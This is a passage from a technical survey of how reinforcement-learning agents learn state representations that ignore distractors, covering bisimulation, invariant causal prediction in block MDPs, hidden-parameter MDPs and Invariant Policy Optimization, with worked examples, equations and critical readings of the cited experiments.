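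An inverse model receives the encodings of two successive observations and predicts the action taken between them. The encoder has to keep what the action changed, such as the position of an arm, but it can ignore clouds, videos, and even a target that stays put whatever the agent does. Freed and colleagues suggest that this kind of omission explains why many methods do badly at Reacher, in which an arm must reach a randomly placed target. VIBES scored 930 there, while the best earlier method scored 598. DBC scored only 89 even though it learns from reward, so a missing target cannot be the whole explanation. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) extends action prediction over longer periods, so that the encoder can also keep features that affect only later control.

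**Separating control from reward.** In 2022, Wang, Du and colleagues proposed Denoised MDPs, which sort information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects reward. For the dish-washing robot, the plates are controllable and relevant, while a chair it can push aside is controllable but irrelevant. A person who keeps bringing dirty plates is relevant but uncontrollable, and the wallpaper is irrelevant and uncontrollable. The method keeps only information that is both controllable and relevant. An agent can safely discard an uncontrollable factor that adds the same amount to the reward whatever the agent does, but not one that determines which action is best, such as a traffic light. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), which proposes a rival method, argues that Denoised MDPs tend to overlook such factors and reports that their results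 with distractors are middling and highly variable.

More recent work divides the same information differently. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) keeps all four kinds in separate parts of its representation. It scored 14% higher than the original world model on tasks without distractors, and the parts that predict reward did not encode changes of background. *CF-JEPA* (2026) trains without reward and keeps only what the agent can control. It can filter out background noise, but its design cannot represent an object that blocks the view of the task.

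**Empowerment.** Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, also do without reward. Their agent learns a set of behaviours, called skills, that lead to distinguishable outcomes. Its empowerment in state $s_0$ is

$$\mathcal E(s_0)=\max_{p(z|s_0)} I(Z;S^+|s_0),$$

where $Z$ is the chosen skill, $S^+$ is a later state, and $I$ measures how much the later state reveals about the skill. A network guesses the skill from encodings of the starting state and the later state. The "forward" encoding of the starting state keeps what the agent can bring about from there. The "backward" encoding of the later state keeps how the agent could have arrived. Two maze positions that differ only in wall colour have the same forward encoding. A spot beside a door that may be locked or open has one backward encoding, because the agent gets there in the same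 way, but two forward encodings, because an open door offers more options. The proofs assume that the network guesses as well as possible and that the encodings hold nothing superfluous.

| Criterion | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Everything visible | Only what exceeds its capacity |
| Bisimulation | Whatever affects present or future reward | Everything else |
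| Action prediction | What the agent's actions change | Backgrounds, but also fixed targets |
| Denoised MDPs | What is both controllable and relevant to reward | Backgrounds, and often relevant factors beyond the agent's control |
| Empowerment | What the agent can bring about, or how it arrived | Whatever has no bearing on control, even if it affects reward |

### What DQN and PPO discard without being told

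Agents also discard information when nobody has given them a criterion for what to discard. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained DQN and PPO agents to find the goal in a simulated copy of a labyrinth built for mice. Both agents saw the maze from above, used the same network up to the output layers, and learned to solve the task. The researchers then measured how similar each agent's internal representations were for different pairs of positions.

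One study compared pairs of positions that have the same best action with pairs that are equivalent under an MDP homomorphism, which extends bisimulation by allowing actions to swap roles. In a two-by-two grid with the goal in the top right corner, for example, moving right from the top left square is equivalent to moving up from the bottom right square. Bisimulation would distinguish these squares because the same action has different effects in them.

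DQN represented homomorphic positions similarly, and PPO represented positions with the same best action similarly. Only 5% of pairs with the same best action are also homomorphic, so the two groupings overlap little. DQN and PPO also collect data differently, so Halvagal and colleagues tested Deep SARSA, which learns values like DQN but learns from its current behaviour like PPO. Its representations resembled DQN's, so the learning objective appears to cause the difference. However, DQN learns values, and homomorphic positions in this maze also have the same value, so DQN may be grouping positions by value rather than by symmetry.

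The difference may affect what an agent can reuse. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps and then moved them to another. Compared with starting afresh, prior training raised DQN's score in five of the six pairings and lowered PPO's in five, though one of DQN's gains was almost zero. In the remaining pairing, DQN's score in Pong fell from 11.8 to 5.9 after training on Space Invaders, where the mirror symmetry runs in the other direction. With three runs per condition and many small differences, the evidence is suggestive, and Halvagal and colleagues describe it as a correlation. It fits what each algorithm keeps, since PPO learns to represent positions alike when they call for the same action, and those positions may call for different actions in the next game.

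### Relevance depends on the training reward and the training states

An agent can safely discard any detail that makes no difference to its current or future reward, under any action it might take and in any situation it will meet. Training can show this only for the reward, actions and situations it included.

Whether a detail is safe to discard can depend on the reward. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues prove that an exact bisimulation representation keeps every variable that influences the training reward, directly or through other variables, so it can also be used for a new reward that depends only on those variables. In their experiment, an encoder trained on walking also supported new policies for standing and running. They expect the same encoder to fail on a task that involves picking up objects, because objects don't affect the walking reward. Bastankhah and colleagues cite this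 limitation as a reason to learn representations without reward, although their own criterion can also discard useful details, such as a traffic light.

The same loss can occur when the reward does not change. Suppose the dish-washing robot earns reward for clean, undamaged plates and trains in homes that have only cold water. Gilded and plain plates come out equally well, so the encoder merges them. In a home with hot water, which strips the gilding, the robot needs the distinction, but the encoder has discarded it. Training in homes with hot water would not help DBC if the robot never used the hot water, because DBC's on-policy metric depends only on the actions the policy takes. Freed and colleagues' proof that their method finds a bisimulation assumes training data that cover all histories and actions. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding information in this way could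 lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent has not seen.

Bisimulation also does not reliably remove a cue that is correlated with reward. The circles and videos in these experiments were unrelated to reward, but the light in the two-door example predicts it. When two observations differ only in the light, the same door has a different expected reward in each, so a metric learned from the pooled data of A and B separates them. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues describe their representation as robust to spurious correlations, but their proof assumes exact distances and concerns variables that do not influence reward. An encoder that learns from samples can use only the correlations in those samples. It may even discard the intended goal. If the coin in CoinRun is always at the end of the level, the end predicts reward just as well, and the encoder can drop the coin.

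## Can invariant causal prediction find the right state variables?

An encoder trained on data pooled across environments may keep the light in the two-door example, because the light predicts reward in that data. In their 2020 paper on block MDPs, Zhang and colleagues instead keep the environments separate and use invariant causal prediction to choose which observed variables belong in the agent's state. They wanted an agent to generalize from two or three training environments, whereas ordinary training can need thousands. Much later work builds on this paper.

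### What may differ between environments

In a block MDP, action $a$ in hidden state $s$ earns $R(s,a)$ and leads to state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$, and both functions are the same in every environment. Only the emission function $q_e(x|s)$, the probability of observation $x$ in state $s$, varies between environments. Each observation can come from only one state, even across environments, so the observations fall into separate blocks, one for each state. For example, if the same image can appear in two kitchens, it has to show the same arrangement of dishes in both.

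The problem could still be arbitrarily hard if each environment had entirely different observations. Zhang and colleagues therefore concentrate on observations that consist of the state variables and some extra variables $\eta$. In the basic version, the extra variables take fresh random values at every step. In the relaxed block MDP they have dynamics of their own, which can differ between environments:

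$$p_e(x'|x,a)=p(s'|s,a)\,p_e(\eta'|s,\eta).$$

The extra variables may depend on the state, but they must not influence it or the expected reward. Examples include a background video, in which each frame follows from the last, and a shadow that moves with a robot's arm.

The theory also makes the causal assumption that variables at one step can affect only the reward at that step and the variables at the next step, and that the next values are independent of each other given the current observation. It also assumes that each environment arises from an intervention that fixes a single variable's value or changes its distribution. According to an appendix, this variable must not be a direct or indirect cause of reward. Otherwise the environments would have different state dynamics and would no longer form a block MDP.

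### Why the state includes indirect causes

Theorem 1 of the paper states that the ancestors of the reward, which are the variables that affect it directly or through other variables, form a valid state in every environment of the family. A valid state here means a model-irrelevance abstraction, the kind of grouping that bisimulation defines.

In CartPole, the ancestors are the cart's position, the pole's angle and the two velocities, which are indirect causes. The next value of each depends only on these four variables and the action, so the search for causes ends there. Two observations that agree on all four variables give the same reward and the same probabilities for the next four values, whatever is in the background. An intervention on the background cannot change this, because no arrow leads from the background to any of the four variables.

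### Selecting variables one target at a time

The theorem assumes that someone knows the causal graph. When the graph is unknown, Zhang and colleagues search for the ancestors with a linear algorithm:

1. Store the agent's experience, labelled by environment, and take the reward as the first target.
2. Run invariant causal prediction on the target, using linear predictors, and keep the variables common to every subset that passes.
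3. Add those variables to the state, and make the next value of each new one a target in turn.
4. Stop when no targets remain.

They tried this on three variables with the dynamics $x_1'=x_1+\epsilon_1$, $x_2'=x_2+\epsilon_2$ and $x_3'=x_2+\epsilon_3$. The third variable is a noisy copy of the second and affects nothing. After training in three environments with different noise, the algorithm kept $x_1$ and $x_2$. A linear dynamics model using only these two had no generalization error when the test environments set $x_3$ to new values. A model using all three variables gave $x_3$ some weight, so its error grew without limit as those values became more extreme.

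Each run of invariant causal prediction can make an error, so Zhang and colleagues use the level $\alpha/n$ for each run, where $n$ is the number of observed variables, to keep the overall chance of error below $\alpha$. With 10 variables and an overall level of 5%, each run uses 0.5%. But a stricter level rejects fewer subsets, and the more subsets pass, the fewer variables they are likely to have in common. The correction therefore makes the algorithm more likely to miss a real cause.

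The number of subsets also doubles with each added variable. There are about a million subsets of 20 variables and a trillion subsets of 40, so the method cannot work on pixels. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the number of causes in advance, or using ordinary regression first to discard variables that do not help prediction.

No algorithm is likely to avoid this computational burden in general. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies the simpler problem of deciding whether any non-empty set of variables predicts a target in the same way in two environments. It proves that this problem is NP-hard, even with linear relations and unlimited data. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of variables, though a particular control task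 may be much easier than the worst case. The paper also proposes an estimator that needs less computation. It penalizes each variable according to how much including it could change the predictions between environments, and it finds the causal variables when the relations among the variables have a suitably simple structure.

Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, avoid statistical testing by starting from a complete model of the task. They define a cause as a minimal set of conditions on the state variables that guarantees an outcome, such as a taxi running out of battery. This is more precise than selecting whole variables, because a condition can specify that the battery is below a certain level. Finding the causes requires a computationally heavy analysis of the whole model, and their taxi task grows from 93 states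 on a 3 × 3 grid to about ten million on a 100 × 100 grid. But causes found in small versions of a task often carried over to larger ones, and on several benchmarks the small models built from the causes gave nearly optimal policies.

### When are two environments enough?

Invariant causal prediction guarantees, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, that every variable it selects is a cause, but it does not guarantee that it finds all the causes. This suits a scientist who wants to avoid false discoveries, but an agent whose state lacks a velocity may fail as badly as one that relies on a spurious feature. The step-by-step search makes omissions worse. If the algorithm misses the pole's angle when searching for causes of the reward, it may never look for the variables that affect the angle.

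Peters and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to identify a target's direct causes in linear models with normally distributed noise. The second environment can change the noise in every candidate variable at once, by random amounts. It can also come from intervening on a single direct cause, provided that all the other direct causes affect that cause, it affects none of them, and the coefficients do not happen to cancel. Their other results require a separate intervention on every variable except the target. Intervening on an effect of the target only rules out that effect as a cause, and intervening on an unrelated variable reveals nothing about the causes.

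All these sufficient conditions involve changing the target's causes, but the block MDP allows changes only outside the ancestors of the reward. Zhang and colleagues rely on the conditions of Peters and colleagues to show that their algorithm can find the right variables, so the two parts of the theory are in tension. Suppose the environments differ only in background colour and the agent behaves the same way in all of them. The reward then has the same distribution everywhere, so the empty set passes the test and the algorithm selects nothing, as in the two-door example.

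The three-variable experiment avoided this outcome by changing the noise in all three variables, including the two that belonged in the state. This provided the necessary variation but also made the state dynamics differ between environments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that invariant causal prediction still finds the causes then, but that the result is no longer a valid abstraction for all the environments together.

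A designer could resolve the tension by varying the agent's starting states or behaviour. If the pole starts nearly upright in one environment and far from upright in another, the distribution of angles differs between them but the physics stays the same. Bastankhah and colleagues similarly draw on the causal literature to argue that an agent has to intervene in its environment to rule out spurious correlations. Zhang and colleagues' theorems do not specify how the agent should do this.

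### Learning the state from images

For images, Zhang and colleagues replace the search over subsets with neural networks. A shared encoder $\phi$ extracts what all the environments have in common, and a separate encoder $\psi$ for each environment extracts the rest. Each encoding has its own dynamics model, $f_s$ for the shared part and $f_\eta$ for the environment-specific part. A decoder $D$ combines their predictions into a prediction of the next image. The dynamics loss is the squared error of that prediction, summed over the training environments:

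$$J_D=\sum_e\mathbb E\Big[\big\|D\big(f_s(a,\phi(x)),\,f_\eta(a,\psi(x))\big)-x'\big\|^2\Big].$$

A second loss, $J_R$, measures how well a reward model predicts the reward from the shared encodings of the current and next images and the action. Finally, a classifier $C$ learns to identify the environment from the shared encoding. The shared encoder trains against the classifier, to make its output as uncertain as possible. With $H$ for the entropy of that output, the full objective to minimize is

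$$J=J_D+\alpha_RJ_R-\alpha_CH(C(\phi)).$$

In a kitchen, for example, the decoder needs the colour of the wallpaper to predict the next image. If the colour were in the shared encoding, the classifier could identify the kitchen, so the objective favours putting it in the environment-specific encoding.

The objective does not ensure that the shared encoding contains all the ancestors of the reward. In CartPole, the reward model receives the encodings of both the current and the next observation, so it does not need the velocities. The environment-specific networks also receive the whole observation and could learn to predict the next image without the shared encoding. The prediction error can therefore be zero even if the shared encoding omits the velocities. When an actor and critic use the same encoder, the critic's loss may train it to include the velocities, because returns depend on them.

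Zhang and colleagues also bound the error in an action's value when the agent uses its learned model. Let $J_R^\infty$ be the largest error in predicted reward over all observations and actions, and $J_D^\infty$ the largest Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next encoding. If the policy's value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between encodings, the error in value is at most

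$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(J_R^\infty+\gamma LJ_D^\infty\big).$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$, and both errors are 0.01. Values then range from 0 to 100. The bound is about 2 when $L=1$, but it is 100 when $L=100$, which is uninformative because two values can never differ by more than 100. The errors are also worst cases over all observations, including those in the test environment, whereas training minimizes average errors in the training environments.

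Another theorem bounds the model's average error in the new environment by its training error plus $2L$ times the distance between the training and new distributions of encodings, where $L$ now measures how sensitive the dynamics are to the encoding. This helps explain why matching encodings across environments might be useful. But the classifier compares encodings only from the training environments, and Zhang and colleagues concede that the theorem's requirements are difficult to guarantee in practice.

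### Results from two training environments

Zhang and colleagues tested the neural method in three ways, each with 10 runs. They report the results as plots that show which method did better, but not the exact scores.

The first test used Cheetah Run, a DeepMind Control Suite task in which a simulated animal runs. The networks learned a dynamics model from two environments with randomly chosen background colours and were tested on two other colours. The method had lower prediction error than both the same method trained on one environment and a single model trained on the pooled data. Invariant risk minimization started with a much higher error that fell very slowly, but Zhang and colleagues found it "very brittle to tune", so this comparison may partly reflect the difficulty of tuning it.

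They then tested imitation from a new camera angle. An expert policy that received the animal's joint positions produced examples seen from two angles, and the imitator had to predict the expert's actions from a third. The imitator's error rose during training, but much more slowly than the errors of the single-environment and pooled methods. Because the experiment measured error in predicted actions, it does not show how far the imitator could run. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that Bica and colleagues developed invariant representations for imitation further in 2021.

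Zhang and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning only in their last test. The task was to swing up and balance a pole, with the physical variables as input instead of images. They added a spurious copy of one state variable, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 at test. They also added an environment number to the observation and a little noise to the true state. The copy had no noise, which encouraged the policy to rely on it in training. Their method had a much smaller generalization gap than ordinary SAC on the pooled data or SAC with invariant risk minimization applied to the critic. Ordinary SAC failed to generalize even without the noise. Since a weak policy can also have a small gap, test returns would have been stronger evidence.

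An experiment by da Costa Cunha and colleagues suggests how much using the right variables can help. They added eight features to CartPole that revealed the best action in training but turned into noise at test. PPO with all the features scored 416 under training conditions and 15 at test, while PPO with only the four physical variables scored 500 in both. With a pole three times as heavy, leaving out the extra features lowered the training score from 490 to about 346 but raised the test score from 14 to about 346. The researchers chose the four variables by hand, so the experiment didn't test whether an algorithm could have found them.

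### What the environment classifier can miss or remove

Invariant causal prediction tests whether the distribution of the reward given the selected variables is the same in every environment. The classifier in the neural method tests whether the encoding itself has the same distribution in every environment, which can conflict with the first requirement.

In the two-door example, the light points left half the time in both A and B, so a classifier using only the light cannot distinguish the environments. The same is true of the coin view. But the two clues agree 77% of the time in A and 65% in B, so a classifier can partly distinguish the environments from an encoding that contains both. A large $\alpha_C$ therefore favours dropping one of them. On the pooled data, the light predicts the reward with a mean squared error of 0.1275, against 0.16 for the coin view, so optimising the objective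 would drop the coin view and keep the light.

This example violates the assumptions of a block MDP because the coin is hidden. In the pole experiment, multiplying the spurious copy by 2 doubled its spread, which the classifier could detect. The light would not give the method such a signal.

The classifier can also push the encoder to remove useful information. Suppose 90% of the plates in a restaurant kitchen are dirty, but only 50% of those in a home kitchen. An encoding that shows which plates are dirty helps the classifier identify the kitchen. If the encoding instead has the same distribution in both kitchens, a robot that relies on it must label the same share of plates dirty in each. A robot that is always right in the restaurant would then call 90% of the plates in the home dirty, and would be wrong about at least 40% of them.

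*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general result of this kind for classification: if the labels have different distributions in two environments, an invariant representation must cause errors in at least one. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match the encodings and minimize training error are "fundamentally flawed" in this situation. The problem also appears in practice. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes experiments with images of digits in which accuracy in the new environment rose quickly and then fell as training continued, and fell further when the label distributions differed more.

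Reinforcement learning can create such differences even when the environments start out alike. If an agent learns to balance a pole sooner in one environment, it sees the pole upright more often there, and the pole's angle begins to reveal which environment the agent is in. The adversarial term then discourages encoding the angle, which is one of the variables the agent needs most.

Researchers have continued to use adversarial classifiers despite this risk. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies one with only a few training environments and reports zero-shot transfer to new ones. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses one to stop robot policies from inferring the task from the scene instead of following the instruction. It notes that making two sources of data completely indistinguishable can be very difficult, but continually shifting the visual features during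 training was enough to keep the policy from relying on them.

### When the physics changes too

A block MDP cannot describe a robot that has to walk on both ice and carpet, because friction affects the next state. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris proposed a model for such cases in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013). All environments share the same reward function and the same dynamics function $T(s'|s,a,\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a hidden parameter, such as friction, that stays fixed within each environment. The agent's state has to include an estimate of $\theta$, so the method keeps this difference between environments instead of discarding it.

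Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs*, combine this model with varying observations. The agent knows which training environment it is in, but not the value of $\theta$. A network $\psi$ turns each environment's label into an estimate of $\theta$, and a shared dynamics model takes that estimate as an input. Training makes the distance between two estimates match how differently the environments behave:

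$$\|\psi(I_1)-\psi(I_2)\|\approx W_2\big(T(\cdot|s,a,\psi(I_1)),\,T(\cdot|s,a,\psi(I_2))\big),$$

where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the labels. In theory the right side is a maximum over all states and actions, but in practice the algorithm averages over those that the agent meets. This resembles the training of Deep Bisimulation for Control, with environments in place of states.

The paper bounds the loss from using environment $i$'s policy in environment $j$ by

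$$\epsilon_R+\gamma\big(\epsilon_T+\epsilon_{\theta_i}+\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|_1\big)\frac{R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)},$$

where the $\epsilon$ terms are errors in the reward, the dynamics and the estimate of $\theta$. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a difference of 0.1 in $\theta$ adds about 5 to the bound, on a scale where returns can reach 100.

Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues varied one physical property in each of five control tasks, such as the mass of a pole or the friction under a walker's feet. They ordered eight settings from A to H and trained on B, C, F and G. Settings D and E tested interpolation, and A and H tested extrapolation. Every method did worse in the new settings than in training, but their method had the highest returns in all the tasks. It also outperformed a version without the distance loss, so giving the model an estimate of $\theta$ does not explain the whole gain.

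In the zero-shot tests, the agent was not given $\theta$, so it used the average of the training estimates. That average should suit the interpolation environments (D and E) better than the extrapolation environments (A and H), yet the results for the two were very similar. The gain may therefore come more from better shared representations than from an accurate estimate of the new physics. With some data from a new environment, the dynamics model could adapt by adjusting only its estimate of $\theta$, and its prediction error fell faster than it did without the distance loss.

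Like the classifier in the earlier method, this method needs training data labelled by environment. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues suggest grouping unlabelled data into environments automatically. Other methods infer the dynamics from the agent's recent experience. *DADP* (2026) takes this approach and argues that many earlier methods fail to remove information that varies within an episode. An estimate of friction, for instance, should not change just because the robot has moved.

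## Can one policy be trained to be optimal in every environment?

Choosing state variables by their causes requires a model of the rewards and the dynamics. Sonar and colleagues' method, Invariant Policy Optimization (IPO), avoids this by applying the invariance principle to the policy itself. They argue that the "causes of successful actions" may be much simpler to identify than everything that determines what happens next. For example, a robot fetching a key needs to know where the key is, but not how the whole room behaves.

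### Best on the representation, in each environment

Let $J^e(\pi\circ\Phi)$ be the expected return in training environment $e$ when an encoder $\Phi$ turns observations into features and a policy $\pi$ chooses actions from those features. IPO looks for the pair that solves

$$\max_{\Phi,\pi}\sum_e J^e(\pi\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\bar\pi}J^e(\bar\pi\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

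This is invariant risk minimization with return in place of prediction error. The constraint requires that no other policy using the same features achieves a higher return than $\pi$ in any environment. In the key-and-door task, features that give the key's position but not its colour satisfy this constraint, because the same route is best for red keys and green ones.

The environments may differ in their dynamics and rewards as well as their images, as long as the best actions stay the same. IPO therefore covers more cases than a block MDP. Sonar and colleagues want a high return in the worst unseen environment, but they leave proving a guarantee of this to future work.

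### A game between policies

Solving the problem directly would mean finding the best policy in every environment for each candidate encoder. Sonar and colleagues avoid this by adapting a method for prediction from Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. Each of the $n$ training environments gets its own policy $\pi^e$, but the agent always acts on the average:

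$$\pi^{\text{av}}=\frac1n\sum_e\pi^e.$$

Training adjusts $\pi^e$ to raise the return of the average policy in environment $e$ alone. This is a game with one player per environment. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its return by changing only its own policy.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averages at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors. Suppose a policy $\mu$ would do better in environment $e$ than the current average. Player $e$ can make the average equal to $\mu$ by replacing $\pi^e$ with $n\mu-\sum_{i\neq e}\pi^i$, so the players were not at an equilibrium. Conversely, if the average is the best policy in each environment, no player can gain by changing its policy.

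The proof requires that sums and multiples of policies are also allowed policies. Action probabilities do not satisfy this, since $n\mu-\sum\pi^i$ may be negative. For discrete actions, IPO therefore averages the networks' scores for each action and then converts the averages into probabilities. For continuous actions, it averages the means and standard deviations of normal distributions. The proof does not fully cover the continuous case, because a standard deviation cannot be negative.

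The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Keep $\Phi$ as the identity, so that the policies receive the raw observation, or improve $\Phi$ with a PPO update on the total return.
2. Take the environments in turn. For each, improve its own policy with PPO while the other policies stay fixed.
3. After each change, recompute the average policy.

Nothing guarantees that these steps reach an equilibrium. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiment with coloured pictures of clothing, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the average classifier relied on colour, and about 75%, when it hardly used colour. The two environments' classifiers had opposite weights on colour, and each update shifted the balance between them the other way. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in the low-accuracy phase, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. Someone with a new task may not know to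 prefer the lower accuracy. *Linear Regression Games* (2020) later provided convergence guarantees for linear regression, but only to approximate solutions. Sonar and colleagues trained IPO for a fixed number of steps.

### Why the encoder often stays fixed

Sonar and colleagues kept the encoder $\Phi$ as the identity in two of their three experiments, and in the other they found little benefit from updating it. They reason that a policy can ignore whatever an encoder would have discarded. A policy on the full observation can act exactly like one on reduced features, but the constraint becomes stricter because the policy has to be at least as good as every other policy that uses the full observation. Ahuja and colleagues' theorem in support of a fixed encoder covers only invertible encoders, which discard nothing.

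The difference matters in the two-door example. If the policies see only the coin view, one policy is best in both A and B. If they see both clues and the clues disagree, the best choice is the lit door in A but the other door in B. No single policy is then best in both environments, so the game has no equilibrium and the outcome depends on the details of training.

With small, plain gradient steps, the average policy would come to follow the light. If the policy is a table of scores or is linear, the players' updates add up to a step in the same direction as ordinary training on the pooled data. That training would lead to the light because following the light instead of the coin view gains 15 percentage points in A and loses 5 in B.

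### Three experiments

**Linear control.** The most convincing numbers come from a control problem that Song and colleagues designed. As in their two-copy example, one part of the observation encodes the state reliably, and the other, the distractor, encodes it differently in each environment. Here the distractor does so through a random matrix. The state has 20 dimensions, and the action is a linear function of the observation. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over 10 runs, of the cost in a new environment (lower is better) when the distractor has 1,000 dimensions.

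| Method | 2 training environments | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the pooled cost | 97.7 ± 5.4 | 78.6 ± 5.4 | 68.8 ± 3.9 |
| The same, with a two-layer policy | 86.2 ± 3.0 | 64.5 ± 1.9 | 51.4 ± 1.0 |
| IPO, fixed encoder | 78.8 ± 3.5 | 52.3 ± 1.8 | 43.2 ± 1.1 |
| IPO, learned encoder | 71.3 ± 2.1 | 53.9 ± 1.1 | 45.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oracle that sees the state | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

With five environments, IPO with a fixed encoder closes 57% of the gap between gradient descent and the oracle, and the difference is far larger than the spread between runs. But with a 100-dimensional distractor, both versions of IPO did worse than the two-layer policy, with costs of 38.5 and 42.5 against 36.3.

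The constraint cannot explain the gain. Each environment encodes the 20-dimensional state along 20 directions of the distractor, so five environments use only 100 of the distractor's 1,000 dimensions. A single set of weights can therefore recover the state from the distractor in all five. A policy with those weights matches the oracle in every training environment and satisfies the constraint exactly, without using the reliable part of the observation. Such policies exist for up to 50 training environments, and Sonar and colleagues used at most 10.

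The gain must therefore come from which of the many admissible policies training finds. The experiments used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each player's steps separately, so IPO did not follow the same path as ordinary gradient descent. Averaging may also help at the start if the players begin with independent random weights, because their average then has smaller weights on the distractor. Song and colleagues had shown that gradient descent can fail to remove such weights later.

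In the key-and-door task, agents trained on 48 small grid worlds, half with red keys and half with green. Over 10 runs, PPO and IPO both earned an average reward of 0.94 with either colour. With grey keys, IPO earned 0.85 (±0.03) and PPO earned 0.80 (±0.12). Given PPO's spread, the 0.05 difference in means could easily be chance. IPO's smaller spread is better evidence in its favour, since it suggests that fewer of its runs went badly.

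This test provides little evidence about cues that correlate with reward. In training, key colour gave no information about the right action. The agent received colour as a number (0 for red, 1 for green and 5 for grey), so grey was far outside the training range. PPO's policies were also about as good as IPO's with both training colours, so the constraint did not favour either set.

Sonar and colleagues trained a simulated robot with a hook to open doors with hinge friction of 0 or 0.1, then tested it at much higher friction. At 1.1, the robot opened 99.0% of the doors when trained with IPO and 96.6% when trained with PPO. At 1.5, the rates were 81.0% (±12.6) and 78.2% (±13.7). With five runs per method, the standard error of that 2.8-point difference is about 8 points. IPO did better at all five friction levels, but the same trained policies were tested at each level, so these aren't five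 independent results.

The robots' technique differed more clearly. All five IPO runs learned to hook the handle. Of the five PPO runs, three pushed with the outside of the hook, one hooked the handle and one mixed the two techniques. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Hooking should be more robust against a stiff hinge, so its small advantage in success rate is surprising.

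In both the key and door experiments, IPO also used half of PPO's learning rate and one network per environment instead of a single network. Sonar and colleagues did not test an average of several networks trained on the pooled data at the lower rate. That test would have shown whether the game adds any benefit beyond averaging.

### The light is admissible

An exact solution to IPO's problem would still follow the light in the two-door example. Both clues satisfy the constraint, because following each clue is the best way to use it in both A and B. The light gives a total return of 0.95 + 0.75 = 1.70 and the coin view gives 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60, so the light maximizes the objective.

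Adding a third environment, C, in which the light is right 30% of the time, would rule this out. An agent that saw only the light would do best in C by going to the unlit door, so no single use of the light would be best in all three environments. But with equal amounts of data from each environment, ordinary training without any constraint would also teach the agent to follow the coin view, because doing so earns a total of 2.40, while following the light earns 2.00.

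The constraint makes a difference if environments like C are rare. With four environments like A and one like C, following the light earns 4.10 and following the coin view earns 4.00. Ordinary training therefore learns to follow the light, which the constraint rules out. But the constraint still allows a mixed rule: go left if both clues point left, and otherwise go right. If $\Phi$ encodes only whether both clues point left, this rule is the best policy in all five environments. It earns 4.05, more than the coin view, so IPO would select it. At test it is right 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

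The constraint is so permissive because $\Phi$ can be very coarse. It can reduce the observation to just the action that a policy recommends. The constraint is then violated only if the agent could do better in some environment by responding to those recommendations differently, such as by always doing the opposite.

### The same action, effect or reward

Invariant risk minimization rejects the light because it compares predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues note that, for squared error and cross-entropy (two standard measures of prediction error), the average of the target given the features determines the best predictor. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove that one predictor can be best in every environment if and only if that average is the same in all of them. They also analyse a simplified version of the coloured digits.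 Shape gives the right label 75% of the time, while colour gives it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. The only predictors that meet the invariance condition are one that uses shape and one that ignores the input.

The equivalence no longer holds when the policy is judged by its return, because expected returns can change a great deal while the best action stays the same. In the digit problem that motivated invariant risk minimization, an agent that earned 1 for each correct label would do best by following colour in both environments. IPO would fail on this problem because it would allow that policy and select it over following shape, by 1.70 to 1.50.

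A condition of intermediate strength comes from Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*. For one-step decisions, they require the effect of an action to be the same in every environment. The effect is the difference in expected reward between that action and a baseline action $a_0$, given the chosen variables $x$:

$$\tau_e(x,a)=\mathbb E^e[R\mid x,a]-\mathbb E^e[R\mid x,a_0].$$

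Applied to the two doors, with "indicated door" meaning the one that the clue points to, the three conditions compare these quantities:

| What must be the same in A and B | Light | Coin view |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | Indicated door in both: passes | Indicated door in both: passes |
| Reward at the indicated door minus reward at the other | 0.90 and 0.50: fails | 0.60 and 0.60: passes |
| Expected reward at the indicated door | 0.95 and 0.75: fails | 0.80 and 0.80: passes |

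The last two conditions give different results if B adds 0.5 to the reward whichever door the agent picks. The expected reward for following the coin view is then 0.80 in A and 1.30 in B, so the coin view fails the reward condition. Its effect is still 0.60 in both, and the agent needs only this effect to choose a door.

Saengkyongam and colleagues note that an invariant effect implies an invariant best action, but that an invariant best action is not enough for their guarantees. They assume that any variables whose effects are invariant in training keep the same effects at test. The best policy based on such variables then does at least as well in the new environment as always taking the same action. IPO's condition does not guarantee this, since following the light earns 0.10 at test, while always choosing the left door earns 0.50. If the possible test environments also include one in which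 the remaining variables are of no use, the policy based on invariant effects has the best worst-case return of all policies.

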